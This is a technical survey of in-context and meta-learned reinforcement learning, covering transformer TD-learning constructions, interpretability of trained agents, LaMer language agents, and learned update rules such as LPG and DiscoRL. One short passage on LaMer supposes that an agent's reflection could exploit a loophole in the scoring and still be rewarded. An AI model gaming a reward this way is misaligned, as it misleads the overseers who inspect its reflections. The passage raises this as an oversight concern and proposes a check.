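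Researchers can work out by hand which weights would make a simple transformer run a known learning algorithm. This proves that a transformer can run the algorithm, but not that a particular trained transformer does, or that it would still do so on inputs unlike those in the tests. The evidence for these three claims comes from different kinds of work and varies a lot in strength.

### What the training methods lead one to expect

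In decision pretraining, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, a network receives sample transitions from a task and one further state, the query, and has to predict the best action in that state. Developers use training tasks that they can solve, so they can supply the right answer. By the Bayesian argument for prediction, the network does best if the probability it assigns to each action equals the probability that the action is optimal, given the sample. In the bandit with payoffs of 0.25 and 0.75, it should therefore assign arm 1 a probability of 75 percent after a single reward from that arm. One would expect the network to narrow down which task it is in and derive an action from that. The training does not require value estimates that improve step by step. If the agent samples its actions from these probabilities, it explores by Thompson sampling, like the expert-imitating agents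 that Ortega and colleagues described.

Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues proposed around the same time, instead trains a transformer to predict the actions an existing reinforcement learning algorithm takes as it learns. Developers run the algorithm on many tasks and record everything from its first poor attempts to its final, competent behavior, and the transformer learns to predict each action from all the steps before it (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025, *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*). Rewards are low early in a record and high later, so a network that predicts well must reproduce the improvement.

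A network trained to match a teacher's choices may calculate them differently from the teacher, though one would expect it to contain the teacher's algorithm, including that algorithm's weaknesses. If the teacher were UCB, for example, a perfect copy would ignore links between arms, even if every training bandit had them.

Laskin and colleagues tested an agent on bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in training, and it still improved as its context grew. Wang, Chandra and Zhang argue that memorized solutions can't explain this and that the network must carry out some kind of reinforcement learning on the context. That seems right, but the test doesn't show which kind.

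Developers can also train a transformer with ordinary reinforcement learning on whole trials, as in RL². The transformer then has no teacher to copy, and the training method gives researchers the least indication of what to look for inside it.

### One temporal-difference step per layer

Suppose a transformer has to predict the value of a state from a record of transitions under a fixed policy. Let φ(s) be a list of numbers that describes state s, its features, and let the value estimate be the dot product of φ(s) with a weight vector w. One step of temporal-difference learning on the whole record is

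$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_{i}\left(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top \phi_i\right)\phi_i$$

The expression in parentheses is the prediction error for the transition from state i to state i+1, with reward R. The vector w starts at zero, and l counts the steps. Wang, Chandra and Zhang build on a construction from their group's earlier work. In that construction, an l-layer transformer with the right weights outputs the value estimate after l steps of this formula.

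In the construction, each transition occupies one column of the input. The column holds the features of the state, the features of the next state multiplied by γ, and the reward. A final column holds the features of the query state, with zeros below. The network uses linear attention, a simplified form that omits the softmax function with which ordinary transformers normalize attention scores. If Z is the table of columns, each layer computes

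$$Z_{l+1} = Z_l + P\,Z_l\,M\,(Z_l^\top Q\, Z_l)$$

The matrices P and Q hold the weights, and M is a fixed mask that stops the query column from influencing the other columns. The chosen weights leave the features unchanged and update only the bottom row, which initially contains the rewards. After every layer, that row holds the current prediction error of each transition. When each state has its own position in the feature list ("one-hot" features), attention multiplies a transition's error by γ and adds the result to every transition that leads into its starting state. It also subtracts the original error from every transition that begins in the same state. The query column accumulates the value estimate with its sign reversed.

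Suppose a record has two transitions, from A to B with reward 0 and from B to the end with reward 1, and γ is 0.9. A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1), and the end has (0, 0), so the end's value is always 0.

| | Error for A→B | Error for B→end | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Layer 1 leaves A's value at 0 because B's value is still 0 when the layer calculates the update. Layer 2 adds 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to A's value. Further layers change nothing because both errors are then zero.

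Each layer carries the reward back by one transition, so a network that works this way needs at least ten layers to compute the value of a state ten transitions before the reward. Researchers can test this prediction. If the record contains the transition from B to the end twice, the sum in the formula counts its error twice, and the value of B alternates between 2 and 0 without settling. Wang, Chandra and Zhang avoid this in their proofs by listing every state exactly once, along with the average features of the states that follow it. Other versions of the formula divide the sum by the number of transitions.

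Depth matters less if the network can store intermediate results in its context. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer with a single linear-attention layer that adds a new column to its own input after every pass. They treat this as a model of chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. With suitable weights, each new column contains the next value of w, so two passes through one layer can replace the two layers in the example. Xie and colleagues prove that the error shrinks geometrically with the number of passes until it reaches a floor that depends on the length of the record, so longer reasoning can't make up for too little experience. This design helps an inspector because every intermediate w remains in the context.

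### Whether training finds these weights

Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove that the construction's predictions approach the true values as the number of layers L grows, with an error of at most γ^L times the largest value of any state. For γ = 0.9 and 30 layers, that is about 4 percent of the largest value. They also prove that the average change that training would make to these weights shrinks to zero as the number of layers goes to infinity. This holds whether the outer loop uses temporal-difference targets or Monte Carlo targets, which are the full returns that followed each state.

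They state the second result by calling the weights a global minimizer of the pretraining loss, which is the size of the average update. Training that reached these weights would therefore stay there on average. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training gets there, and the average update could also vanish at other, worse weights. The theorem also assumes linear attention, identical weights in every layer and a restricted pattern of nonzero weights.

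Their experiments close part of this gap. They trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 small random tasks and repeated this 20 times for each type of target. Averaged over the runs, the weights matched the construction apart from mild noise, and prediction errors on new tasks fell as the record grew longer. Networks trained on Monte Carlo targets, which involve no bootstrapping, still learned to bootstrap, so here, too, the outer-loop algorithm did not determine the inner-loop one.

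A reinforcement learning agent has to improve its policy as well as predict values. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, found transformer weights that implement two algorithms for doing this. One is SARSA, which learns the value of each action in each state from the actions the agent takes. The other is an actor-critic method. In their design, one layer of linear attention receives a short stretch of experience and the current w, and outputs an updated w. The agent then acts according to the new w, producing the next stretch of experience. The training target is the exact w that SARSA would have computed, which is far more informative than the actions a network is trained to predict in algorithm distillation.

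For this setup, Liang and Lai prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps approaches a correct solution exponentially fast if the weights start close enough to one and the training tasks are varied enough. They describe this as the first guarantee that training converges for in-context reinforcement learning. There are many correct solutions, because doubling one weight matrix and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. The guarantee doesn't apply to a network that starts far from all of them. In the experiments, the relevant weights started at small random values, and training on 5,000 random tasks still recovered the construction almost exactly.

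On 100 new tasks, the trained networks earned nearly the same returns as the algorithms they had imitated. The SARSA network also found the shortest safe path along a cliff, a task unlike those in training. This generalization is less surprising if the weights equal those in the construction, because the layer then computes the SARSA update for every input in the right format. Reading the weights would establish this without further tests.

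This kind of certainty depends on the simplifications. A single-head network with ordinary softmax attention did not match the teacher, but a network with two parallel attention operations and a different nonlinearity did. The results also depended on the input format. For the actor-critic method, Liang and Lai had supplied precomputed terms that describe how the policy's probabilities depend on its parameters. When they replaced these terms with raw features, the network no longer recovered the exact policy update.

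### A transformer that learned a different method

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, started from a trained network instead of a known algorithm. They trained a small standard transformer, with 3 layers and 512 numbers per token, by decision pretraining, then investigated how it chose its actions.

Their first set of tasks used five-by-five grids with a reward in an unknown cell. The second used mazes shaped like binary trees, up to seven levels deep, with a reward at one of the endpoints. The network received each state as a random list of ten numbers, with similar lists for nearby states. Every task had new lists, so the network could not recognize places from training. The context was a record of largely random exploration, followed by the query state. During training, this record covered up to 200 steps in the grids and 800 in the mazes.

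In new grids, the agent achieved nearly the maximum return once its context contained a single encounter with the reward. Fang and Rajan compared it with two versions of Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that learns the value of each action in each state. Both did clearly worse, even though they trained on the same record until their estimates stopped changing. In other tests, the record contained only a roundabout path to the reward. The agent took the shortest path in over 60 percent of these tests, compared with 2 percent for random choices, and it often went through states missing from the record. Ordinary Q-learning with a table can't find such shortcuts because it has no information about states it never visited. The comparison somewhat favors the transformer, though, because it had trained on many grids with the same layout.

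Fast learning could still come from a familiar kind of algorithm. Fang and Rajan looked for learned values, as in model-free methods such as Q-learning, and for planning with a model of the environment, as in model-based methods.

To test whether the network represented values, they trained linear probes to predict the current state's value from the query token. In the grids, the probes worked well, but they worked even better for a variant of value based on straight-line distance to the reward, although the agent could not move diagonally. This would make sense if the network stored positions on a map and the probe read distance from them. In the mazes, the probes were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent from farther away. The temporal-difference construction can't explain the longer routes either, because three layers of it would carry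 a reward back only three steps.

To test for planning, they measured how strongly each token in the record influenced the choice of action. Tokens near the current state or the reward mattered, while those for the states in between had little or no influence. When they blocked the query token from attending to any token about a given intermediate state, the network could still choose correctly. A network that planned by tracing a path when choosing an action would have needed that information.

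For the grids, Fang and Rajan propose that the network combines neighboring transitions into a map, calculates the direction from the current state to the reward, and moves that way. Probes recovered position and direction by the second layer. Blocking attention to tokens near the current state or the reward hurt performance when done in the second layer, but not in the first or third, which suggests that the network compares the two positions in the second layer.

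The network uses a different method in the mazes. In a full maze of 127 states, the best move is toward the root in all but the six states on the path from the root to the reward. The network moves toward the root by default. According to Fang and Rajan, the tokens in the record exchange information and mark the transitions on the path to the reward. The query token can then simply find a marked token that contains the current state and copy the correct move from it.

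Their interventions fit this account. In the last layer, the query token needed only the tokens about its own state. Of these, the ones on the path were enough, even if they recorded a move away from the reward. When the query token could use only tokens off the path, its choices got worse.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the network's methods are neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense. For the mazes, this conclusion depends on how "model-based" is defined, because marking a path before the query token uses it looks a lot like planning in advance. The blocking tests could not detect such planning, because they cut only the query token's direct access to the record and left the exchange among the other tokens intact. The tests do count against planning at the moment of decision. Earlier researchers, including Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues with their two-stage task, had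 inferred something like model-based planning from behavior, so looking inside a network can considerably change how its behavior is interpreted.

In both accounts, and in the temporal-difference construction, the transformer stores intermediate results in the tokens of past transitions, so recording only the token that produces the action would miss much of the computation. The evidence for what these tokens contain comes mostly from probes, which can detect information the agent doesn't use, as they did in recurrent networks. The blocking tests show which tokens matter but not which of their contents do. A more direct test would be to change the direction stored in a token and see whether the agent turns accordingly.

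According to the grid account, the agent follows a direction, so it would walk into a wall placed between it and the reward, even if the record contained a way around. Every grid had the same open layout, so the high returns in new grids don't show whether the agent can navigate an environment with obstacles.

### Temporal-difference signals in a language model

Language models are much larger and are trained mostly to predict text. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) examined the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In the first task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. Each run had 30 rounds, the first seven with random actions. Over 100 runs, the model scored well above chance and often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter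 version stayed near chance. Q-learning described the larger model's choices better than a formula that considers only immediate rewards, and far better than one that simply repeats frequent actions.

Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine Llama's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express another network's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are usually easier to interpret than the 8,192 numbers Llama uses to represent each token, because a single number often contributes to several unrelated concepts. The team searched for features that rose and fell with the prediction error of a Q-learning agent. The best match, in block 34 of the model's 80 blocks of layers, had a correlation of 0.58.

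When they then switched this feature off, the model earned less and its choices became less like those of Q-learning. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not change its choices in this way. When they set the matching feature to a strongly negative value, later activity also tracked values and prediction errors less closely.

Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama had to predict the moves of a Q-learning agent in a grid, and its predictions got worse when the team switched off four features with correlations of at least 0.75. The other task had no rewards. Llama was given a random walk through a network of 15 nodes and had to predict the next node. Temporal-difference learning can also estimate which states tend to follow which, and one feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the error of such a learner. The highest correlation with simple surprise at the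 next node was only 0.18. Switching off the feature that tracked the learner's error reduced accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent. This loss is substantial because each node had several possible successors, so even perfect knowledge of the network would not make the next node certain.

The interventions make this stronger evidence than a probe alone, but it does not yet show that Llama runs temporal-difference learning. A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. The team also picked the best match from many features and compared it with the least related one, so other features that carry information about rewards might have done as much damage when switched off. Temporal-difference learning also needs a step that uses the error to correct a stored value, and Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not traced the circuit behind these signals.

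The findings also may not generalize to new tasks. The team trained separate autoencoders for each task, so the results don't establish that the same mechanism operates in all three. Before using the feature from block 34 to monitor how Llama learns in a new task, an inspector would need to check that it still represents the same thing.

### Language agents trained across several attempts

Llama's ability to learn from rewards in its context was a by-product of its training. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to do this. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so with meta-reinforcement learning. Their method, LaMer, follows the same principle as RL². The agent, based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, gets up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting point. After a failed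 attempt, it writes a reflection on what happened and a plan for the next try. The reflection and the record of the attempt then go into its context.

The outer loop gives an action credit for rewards in later attempts too. If $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from step t to the end of attempt n, and N is the number of attempts, the credit is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

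The discount factor γ_traj determines how much later attempts count. Suppose success is worth 1, and the agent can play its first attempt in two ways. A direct approach succeeds half the time but teaches the agent nothing, so later attempts also succeed half the time. An exploratory approach succeeds 30 percent of the time but raises the success rate of later attempts to 90 percent. Training on single attempts favors the direct approach. With γ_traj at 0.6, each approach is worth about 0.70. At 0.9, the exploratory approach is worth 0.92 and the direct approach 0.83. Jiang and colleagues used 0.6 by default and found that the best setting varied by task.

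The table shows success rates, in percent, for LaMer and for the paper's strongest agent trained on single attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Task | Single-attempt training, first attempt | Single-attempt training, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
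| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt but much better on later ones, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some early success for information. A test that allowed only one attempt would have ranked it lower on both. The two methods used the same number of attempts in training, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts have to run one after another.

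LaMer also did better than the ordinary agent on some tasks it had not trained on. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four types of task in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0 percent of tasks that involve cooling an object, against 58.1 percent for the ordinary agent, and on 50.2 percent of tasks with two objects, against 36.0 percent. The new tasks took place in the same kind of household as the old ones, so these results are evidence only about closely related tasks. Jiang and colleagues present adaptation to completely novel environments as a future possibility.

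They measured the agent's behavior, not how it computes its actions, so it is unknown whether its learning resembles temporal-difference learning, the methods that Fang and Rajan found, or something else. The agent did better with only its reflections in context than with both the reflections and the record of earlier attempts (80.5 against 74.4 percent on Minesweeper, and 92.8 against 89.1 percent on Webshop). On Sokoban, it reached 56.4 percent with only the reflections and 34.8 percent with only the record. The reflection-only version is useful to an inspector because everything the agent learns from one attempt to the next has to pass through text that people can read.

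People may still misread a reflection. Training rewards a reflection for the success of the next attempt, not for accuracy, so one that described a loophole in the scoring would be rewarded just as much. The wording could also influence the model in ways a reader wouldn't notice. An inspector could check for this by rewording a reflection without changing its meaning, or by changing one piece of advice in it, and then comparing the agent's next attempts.

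## Learned update rules that train other agents

Unlike a memory-based learner, a learned update rule changes the weights of the agent it trains, so it replaces an algorithm such as PPO. Developers can apply one finished rule to many agents, including agents with architectures and environments that were not used in the outer loop. Any flaw in the rule then affects all of them.

### Learned Policy Gradient

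Earlier attempts to learn an update rule kept the value function from hand-written algorithms. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), in which the outer loop learns both what the agent should predict and how it should use the predictions.

The agent has two outputs for each state: its policy, and a vector y of 30 positive numbers that add up to 1. Nobody specifies what these numbers should mean. LPG is a recurrent network that processes 20 steps of experience at a time, from the last step back to the first. For each step, it receives the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and y for the current and the next state. It outputs a number π̂ for the action and a target ŷ for the vector. If φ stands for the agent's weights, as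 it did for MAML, the update is

$$\Delta\phi \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a|s)\,\hat{\pi} \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\phi D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\phi(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)\right]$$

The first term makes the action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term moves y toward ŷ, and α_y sets how strongly. If π̂ were always the return that followed the action, this would be REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods. If it were the return minus V(s), this would be an actor-critic method. LPG can compute returns because it works backward and has already processed the later rewards when it reaches an earlier action.

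Many training episodes last much longer than 20 steps, some up to 2,000, so an action's rewards often come after the 20-step stretch that LPG receives. To account for them, LPG has to make y represent something useful, such as expected future reward, and use y at the end of the stretch in place of the missing rewards. It has to learn both at once because y doesn't affect the policy until LPG uses it.

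Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 toy tasks. Most were grids with objects to collect or avoid, and the rest were chains of states in which the first action determines a reward at the end. On most of these tasks, agents trained with LPG did better than agents trained with A2C, a standard actor-critic method that the team also used in the outer loop. A variant of LPG that received a hand-written value function and learned only π̂ did much worse, so learning what to predict seems to have mattered.

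To find out what y had come to represent, the team trained a small network to predict the true values of states from y in grids, then tested it on new grids. It was almost as accurate as ordinary temporal-difference learning at the discount factor in use (0.995), and it could also recover the values for lower discount factors, which a single value estimate can't provide. The test doesn't show how much of this information LPG uses. LPG condenses each 30-number vector into a single number before processing it further, so it probably can't use the values for different discount factors separately.

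Temporal-difference learning provably converges to the correct values when the agent stores one value per state. LPG has no such guarantee, and its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. They did neither in the grids, where two vectors with different random starting values became almost identical.

Agents trained with the same rule, LPG, exceeded human scores on 14 of 57 Atari video games. This is surprising because most of the rule's training tasks were small enough for an agent to store its policy in a table. Overall, though, LPG performed worse than A2C on Atari. The games also weren't entirely new to the procedure, because the team had used Breakout and Boxing to select the best rule and its settings before testing on the full set. Transfer improved with the number of training tasks, and the chains with delayed rewards helped in particular.

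### Training a rule through the updates it causes

The outer loop must determine how a change to the rule would affect the agents that the rule trains. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) explains that most common update rules are differentiable, so the result of several updates in a row is differentiable too. The meta-gradient is the derivative of the agent's final performance with respect to the rule's parameters.

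Take an agent with a single weight that starts at 0 and should be 1, and a rule that closes a fraction c of the remaining gap at every update. After two updates, the weight is 1 − (1 − c)². With c = 0.1, the weight is 0.19 and its derivative with respect to c is 2(1 − c) = 1.8. Raising c by 0.01 would bring the weight about 0.018 closer to 1, so the outer loop raises c. For a learned rule, the meta-network's weights θ take the place of c, and the agent's expected return G takes the place of closeness to 1:

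$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M,\,\phi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \phi_N}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\phi_N} G(\phi_N)\right]$$

The gradient of the agent's return with respect to the update rule's parameters is the product of two factors. The first is how the agent's weights after N updates change with those parameters, and the second is how the return changes with those weights. MAML uses the same calculation to adjust the agent's starting weights instead of an update rule.

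Computing the first factor requires storing or recomputing the intermediate results of every update, which limits how many updates the meta-gradient can cover. In LPG's training, an agent's lifetime lasted between 1 and 30 million steps, or roughly 780 to 23,000 updates of 1,280 steps each, but the meta-gradient covered only five updates at a time. DiscoRL's covered 20, which required special engineering. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the techniques used, reordering the derivative calculations, which cut memory use more than tenfold in typical setups.

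Since the window moves along the whole lifetime, the outer loop optimizes late learning as well as early learning. But it gives no direct credit to a change in the rule that helps only hundreds of updates later. This may favor rules whose benefits show up quickly.

### DiscoRL's agent and meta-network

Google DeepMind's *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev et al., *Nature*, 2025) scaled up this approach. Its method, DiscoRL, produced two main rules, Disco57 and Disco103, named after the number of environments used to discover them. The agent has five outputs.

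| Output | Meaning | Where its target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π(s) | Probability of each action | Meta-network |
| Prediction y(s) | None preset; one vector per state | Meta-network |
| Prediction z(s, a) | None preset; one vector per state and action | Meta-network |
| Action value q(s, a) | Expected return after taking action a | Hand-written formula |
| Auxiliary policy p(s, a) | The agent's policy one step later, if it takes action a | The policy that the agent actually has at the next step |

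The two kinds of free prediction correspond to the state values and action values of hand-written algorithms, but the outer loop can give them any other meaning.

To produce one update, DiscoRL goes through four steps:

1. The agent acts for a stretch of time, and the system records its outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes.
2. The meta-network processes the record from the last step to the first, like LPG, and outputs targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ for every step.
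3. Hand-written code computes the targets q̂ and p̂.
4. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs toward the targets.

Leaving out the weights on the separate terms, the agent's loss is

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[D(\hat{\pi}, \pi_\phi) + D(\hat{y}, y_\phi) + D(\hat{z}, z_\phi) + D(\hat{q}, q_\phi) + D(\hat{p}, p_\phi)\right]$$

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. LPG assigns one number to the action that the agent took. DiscoRL's meta-network outputs a full probability distribution over actions. If the agent currently chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target is 80 to 20, the update moves the policy part of the way there.

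The meta-network is small. An independent copy of Disco103 that the developer Asystemoffields published as *disco-103* has 754,778 parameters. According to its description, the inputs include advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent's value estimate. Part of what DiscoRL learned therefore builds on value estimates computed with a known formula, and someone who wants to understand the rule can take those estimates as given.

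### What keeps the rule general

DiscoRL's meta-network receives only the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes, which have the same form in every environment. It doesn't receive observations directly. If it received screen images, it could learn solutions to particular games, such as when to move the paddle in Breakout, instead of learning how to learn. The meta-network also treats all actions alike, applying the same weights to each action's numbers and averaging the results. The rule therefore works for any number of actions and can't learn to prefer, say, the third one.

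These choices make it harder for a rule to specialize, but not impossible. Rewards and episode lengths differ between games, and the agent's predictions depend on what it observes, so a rule could in principle recognize a familiar game indirectly. To reduce this risk, LPG clears its network's memory at every episode boundary. In early experiments, this improved generalization by making patterns specific to one environment harder to exploit.

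The outer loop also discourages extreme updates. During discovery, DiscoRL's objective penalizes policy targets that lie far from the agent's current policy. LPG similarly penalizes large values of π̂ and ŷ, and its training tended to be very unstable without these penalties. Such penalties affect θ only while the outer loop is still changing it, so they do not act as a safety limit on the finished rule, which never compares a policy target with the current policy.

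The rule should still tend to call for moderate changes on experience like that in the outer loop, because excessive changes hurt its performance in training. On unfamiliar experience, it could call for a complete switch from one action to another, and the loss above would move the policy in that direction. The clipping in PPO isn't a real constraint either, but it is part of every update.

### How well DiscoRL performs

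The team discovered Disco57 on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, using 1,024 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores for 64 hours. They then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on the same games. These agents reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, higher than agents trained with any earlier rule. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score.

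The new agents started from scratch, but the rule had been optimized on these same games, so 13.86 is a score on the outer loop's training tasks. The measure also ignores the worst quarter of results, where an agent may have learned little. Two random seeds per game give little evidence of how often the rule fails on a game where it usually succeeds. This may matter little to someone choosing an algorithm, but someone assessing the rule's reliability would want to see the discarded quarter first.

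Tests in environments outside the discovery set provide better evidence of generality. Disco57 performed well on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. It also transferred to Crafter, a survival game, and NetHack, a dungeon game displayed in text characters, whose observations and actions are very different from Atari's. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or exceeded the best existing methods on several such benchmarks, and that it worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those used for discovery. They call these evaluations zero-shot because the rule stayed the same, although each agent still had to be fully trained.

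For Disco103, the team added ProcGen and the 30 tasks of DMLab, a set of three-dimensional environments, and ran discovery on 2,048 cores for 60 hours. The broader set produced a stronger rule. When they ran discovery on simple grid-worlds similar to LPG's instead, the resulting rule was much weaker on Atari. The rule's quality therefore depends on the number and complexity of the training tasks, which people choose, and a rule can work well on simple tasks but be of little use on hard ones.

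Human-designed games may not be necessary to train such a rule, however. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an independent project, ran DiscoRL's procedure on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from randomly generated neural networks. The resulting rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people. The table shows average returns on those six after 4 million steps, with five agents per entry. DQN is a hand-written algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network.

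| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's discovery run used 224.8 million steps of experience, less than 1 percent of the roughly 34 billion that Disco57 needed, and Gaspard ran it only once. It is therefore unclear whether random games could produce a competitive rule.

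The Disco103 column may be more informative. This rule came from one of the largest discovery runs so far, yet it lost to DQN on four of six tasks. The conditions differed a lot from those in the *Nature* paper. The agents were small, received the game console's memory contents instead of images, and trained for a fraction of the usual time. The result is compatible with the benchmark scores, but it suggests that they hold for a certain kind of agent and training length, and that a developer who uses the rule elsewhere has to test it again.

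More seeds would help because scores varied widely between runs. On Space Invaders, three of GREMLIN's five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34, worse than with the untrained rule.

### A rule with its own memory

DiscoRL has a second recurrent network, which LPG lacks. It runs forward through the agent's lifetime, advancing once per update, and its hidden state influences the targets that the meta-network produces. This makes the rule itself a memory-based learner that can respond to how training has gone so far. The same batch of experience can therefore lead to different updates early and late in an agent's life, even if the rule's weights are frozen. Luo and Li (2026) point out in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* that freezing those weights doesn't freeze the rule's internal state.

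Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested what this memory does in Disco103, using small tasks such as Catch, in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. In one experiment, Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant, which changes the numbers the rule receives but not the best behavior. With its memory intact, the rule trained agents to at least 80 percent of the best possible score for every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule reached that level only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory apparently helps the rule work when rewards are very small.

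Luo also transplanted memory between training runs. A new agent with tiny rewards received the memory state from a run with either equally tiny or very large rewards. Luo then either let that state keep changing or reset it to its original value after every update.

| Source of the memory | Free to change | Restored after every update |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the same reward scale | 0.90 | 0.93 |
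| Run with very large rewards | 0.53 | 0.02 |

With a mismatched memory that couldn't change, the agent learned almost nothing, even though the rule's weights, the task and the agent's architecture were the same as in the successful runs. Anyone reproducing or auditing an agent's training therefore has to record the state of this memory along with the rule's weights. The mismatch made little difference when the new agent's rewards were very large.

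The memory doesn't always have to keep changing, though. In a larger version of Catch, Luo froze it after 400 updates, and the final score was 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the normal rule and 0.79 with the memory held at zero. If this holds more widely, developers could freeze the rule early in an agent's life and lose little performance. The evidence so far comes from a single-author preprint. In a simplified version of Breakout, even removing the memory did little harm.

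Another of Luo's experiments shows how easily the rule can be credited with adaptation that has a different cause. After the effects of the actions in Catch were reversed, agents trained with Disco103 recovered much faster than agents trained with DQN. But the DQN agents had been learning from a larger store of old experience, most of which the reversal had made misleading. When the stores were the same size, the DQN agents recovered slightly faster.

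Luo and Li then placed Disco103 in teams where the agent's partner was also learning. None of the environments used to discover the rule had included such a partner. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent played with the original, untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the team's gain didn't show that the agent had become more capable on its own. When training ran eight times as long, Disco103 overtook a multi-agent version of PPO, including in tests with unfamiliar partners. The preprint presents its findings as general laws, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from a handful of simulated tasks.

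### Rules written as code

An outer loop can also search over programs instead of network weights. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) represented loss functions as graphs of simple operations and evolved them, keeping the variants that trained the best agents. The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning when it started from scratch on simple tasks. Starting from DQN, it found two variants that resembled recent hand-written methods for preventing overestimated values. The researchers could recognize these similarities because the search produced formulas. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* instead learns a single function within a mathematical framework that also includes PPO.

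Language models have made it possible to search over complete training procedures, because they can propose code changes that still run, while random edits usually break the code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had a language model write a population of update rules in Python. They used each rule to train agents on five standard control tasks, five times per task, and scored the rule by the best return from each run. The language model then either rewrote one component of a rule or combined two rules, using the training results and error messages as guidance. A new rule replaced the weakest one in its population if it scored at least as well as the population's average. The search ran for ten generations, each taking about 30 hours on four graphics processors.

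The team banned actor-critic designs, temporal-difference errors and bootstrapped values to push the search toward unfamiliar ideas. The two best rules, both written by GPT-5.2, train a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. CG-FPD trains the policy to copy the first action of the best plans. DF-CWP-CP adjusts the policy directly to improve the outcomes the model predicts. The table shows their returns on two tasks used in the search and two new ones, alongside those of PPO and SAC, a hand-written algorithm for continuous actions.

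| Task | In the search? | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | n/a | −106 | −109 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

The evolved rules are competitive on some tasks and clearly worse on others. All the figures show peak performance in each training run, and agents trained with the evolved rules often declined afterward. The search could not select against this decline because it scored rules only on peak performance. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules recombine known mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update.

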